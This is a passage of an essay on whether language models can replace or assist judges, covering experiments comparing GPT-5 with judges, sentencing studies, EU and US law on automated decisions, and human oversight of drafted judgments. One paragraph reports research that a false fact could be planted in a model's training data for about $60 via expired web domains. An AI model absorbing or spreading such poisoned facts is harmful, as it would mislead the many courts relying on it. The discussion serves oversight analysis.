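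But the judges had responded to something the experimenters chose because it was legally irrelevant. Weizenbaum valued compassion in judges, but if a sympathetic defendant has a better chance of overturning his conviction, an unsympathetic one has a worse chance on the same evidence. On a question of guilt, the judges' behaviour was a fault, and their written reasons made it harder to find. Compassion is much easier to justify in sentencing, where the law usually lets a judge consider what sort of person the offender is. The evidence is also thin, since the 31 judges were divided among four versions of a single case, with about eight judges for each version.

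In a follow-up, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case that 61 federal judges had already decided, about which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, compared with about half the time for the judges. The judges' departures from the law are harder to attribute to wisdom here, because they had not favoured the more sympathetic party. Some judges had to apply a firm rule and others a flexible standard. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, though the difference could have been due to chance. Under the flexible standard, a judge who gave the "wrong" answer might only have weighed the circumstances differently from the researchers.

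Sentencing is a better test of judgement, but it is hard to score. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' sentences with the judges' average sentence. Every model's sentences were closer to this average than the judges' own were. The researchers acknowledged that nobody knows the correct sentence but argued that the models' sentences must be closer to any plausible one.

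A model can match judges' average sentence more closely than the judges themselves do and still choose worse sentences. Suppose three judges give two, four and six years for the same crime. Their average is four years, and their sentences differ from it by 1⅓ years on average. A model's sentence of five years differs from it by only one, so the model counts as more accurate than the judges. But if the right sentence was two years, the model's sentence is three years off, while the judges' sentences are two years off on average. The comparison is still useful because it can show how much judges differ, and it is unjust if one offender serves three times as long as another merely because a different judge heard the case. A court could use a model to find such differences without using it to set sentences.

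A model that follows precedent strictly may also be less objective than it looks. In a 2024 insurance dispute, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked language models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Supporters say this practice can show judges what words ordinarily mean and leave less to their own choice. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that it makes judging more objective. The judge still has to choose a model and word the question, and the wording can change the answer. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, gave ChatGPT five legal questions in 2,000 wordings each, and its answers varied.

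Outsiders might influence a model's answers too. A speaker at a panel reported by Harvard Law School described research suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60, by buying expired web domains. A human judge can also be misled or bribed, but that affects only her own cases, while thousands of courts might use the same model.

### What the law requires

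European law has dealt with automated decisions mainly by requiring that a person take part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their own views and contest the decision.

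The word "solely" could let companies avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to someone else. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but it gave her only general information. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain how it calculated the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it wouldn't know.

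The same court went further in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. It held that people are entitled to an explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. The explanation could, for example, show how different data would have changed the result. Because customers can contest what they are told, a credit score may now be easier to challenge than a banker's hunch.

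The EU's AI Act puts duties on the people who build and use AI. It classes systems that help courts interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. Article 14 requires designers to ensure that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The Act's preamble adds that people must still make the final decision in court.

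These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law postponing them had come into force. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as courts, employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

In 2026, California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone, a year after the governor vetoed a broader bill. The effect of "alone", like that of "solely" in the GDPR, depends largely on what the person who approves the decision does.

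### Does a human signature secure judgement?

Some courts are already experimenting with having a language model draft the judgment and a judge approve it. In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) call this approach "simulated judgments". The model helps write the opinion, while the judge keeps "ultimate epistemic control" and responsibility for the result. Responsibility is easier to secure than control, since the judge's signature shows whom to complain to. Control depends on whether the judge would notice that the draft was wrong and act on it.

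Experience elsewhere is not encouraging. In 2014, Poland introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. This was more likely because the clerks lacked the time to check, or worried about what their supervisors would say, than because the program was nearly always right. The program had arguably made the decisions, by the test the Court of Justice later used against SCHUFA.

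Judges have more time and independence than clerks, but they may not know how much a machine has influenced them. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had referred to a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The company would not disclose how it weighted the factors. The court upheld Loomis's six-year sentence because other factors supported it. It allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the score did not determine the sentence, but neither the judge nor anyone else can check what the judge would have done without the score.

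Academics also sign work they have not written. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a blog post about the war crimes experiment, appeared under Posner and Saran's names with a note that the language model Claude had written it. The post concludes that AI should support human judgement rather than replace it. The note makes the attribution honest, and a small error in a summary of a paper does readers little harm, but a defendant would have more reason to ask whether the judge had reached the decision herself.

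Buchanan had already said that a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. He also asked how a program could give a manager enough information about its output for him to accept responsibility for it. MYCIN could list the rules it had used. A language model can write a fluent explanation of any draft, but the explanation may not describe how the model produced the draft, so a judge who reads it could become more confident without knowing any more.

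Besides asking judges to be careful, courts could check whether they defer to a model's drafts. A judge could write down her provisional decision before seeing the model's draft, so that reviewers could tell whether the draft changed her mind. This would take up much of the time the model was supposed to save, but a court could require it in only a random sample of cases. The court could also run a training exercise that includes a few drafts with serious mistakes, such as a nonexistent precedent or an ignored defence, and count how many of these the judges sign. If they sign most of them, the model is in effect deciding the cases.
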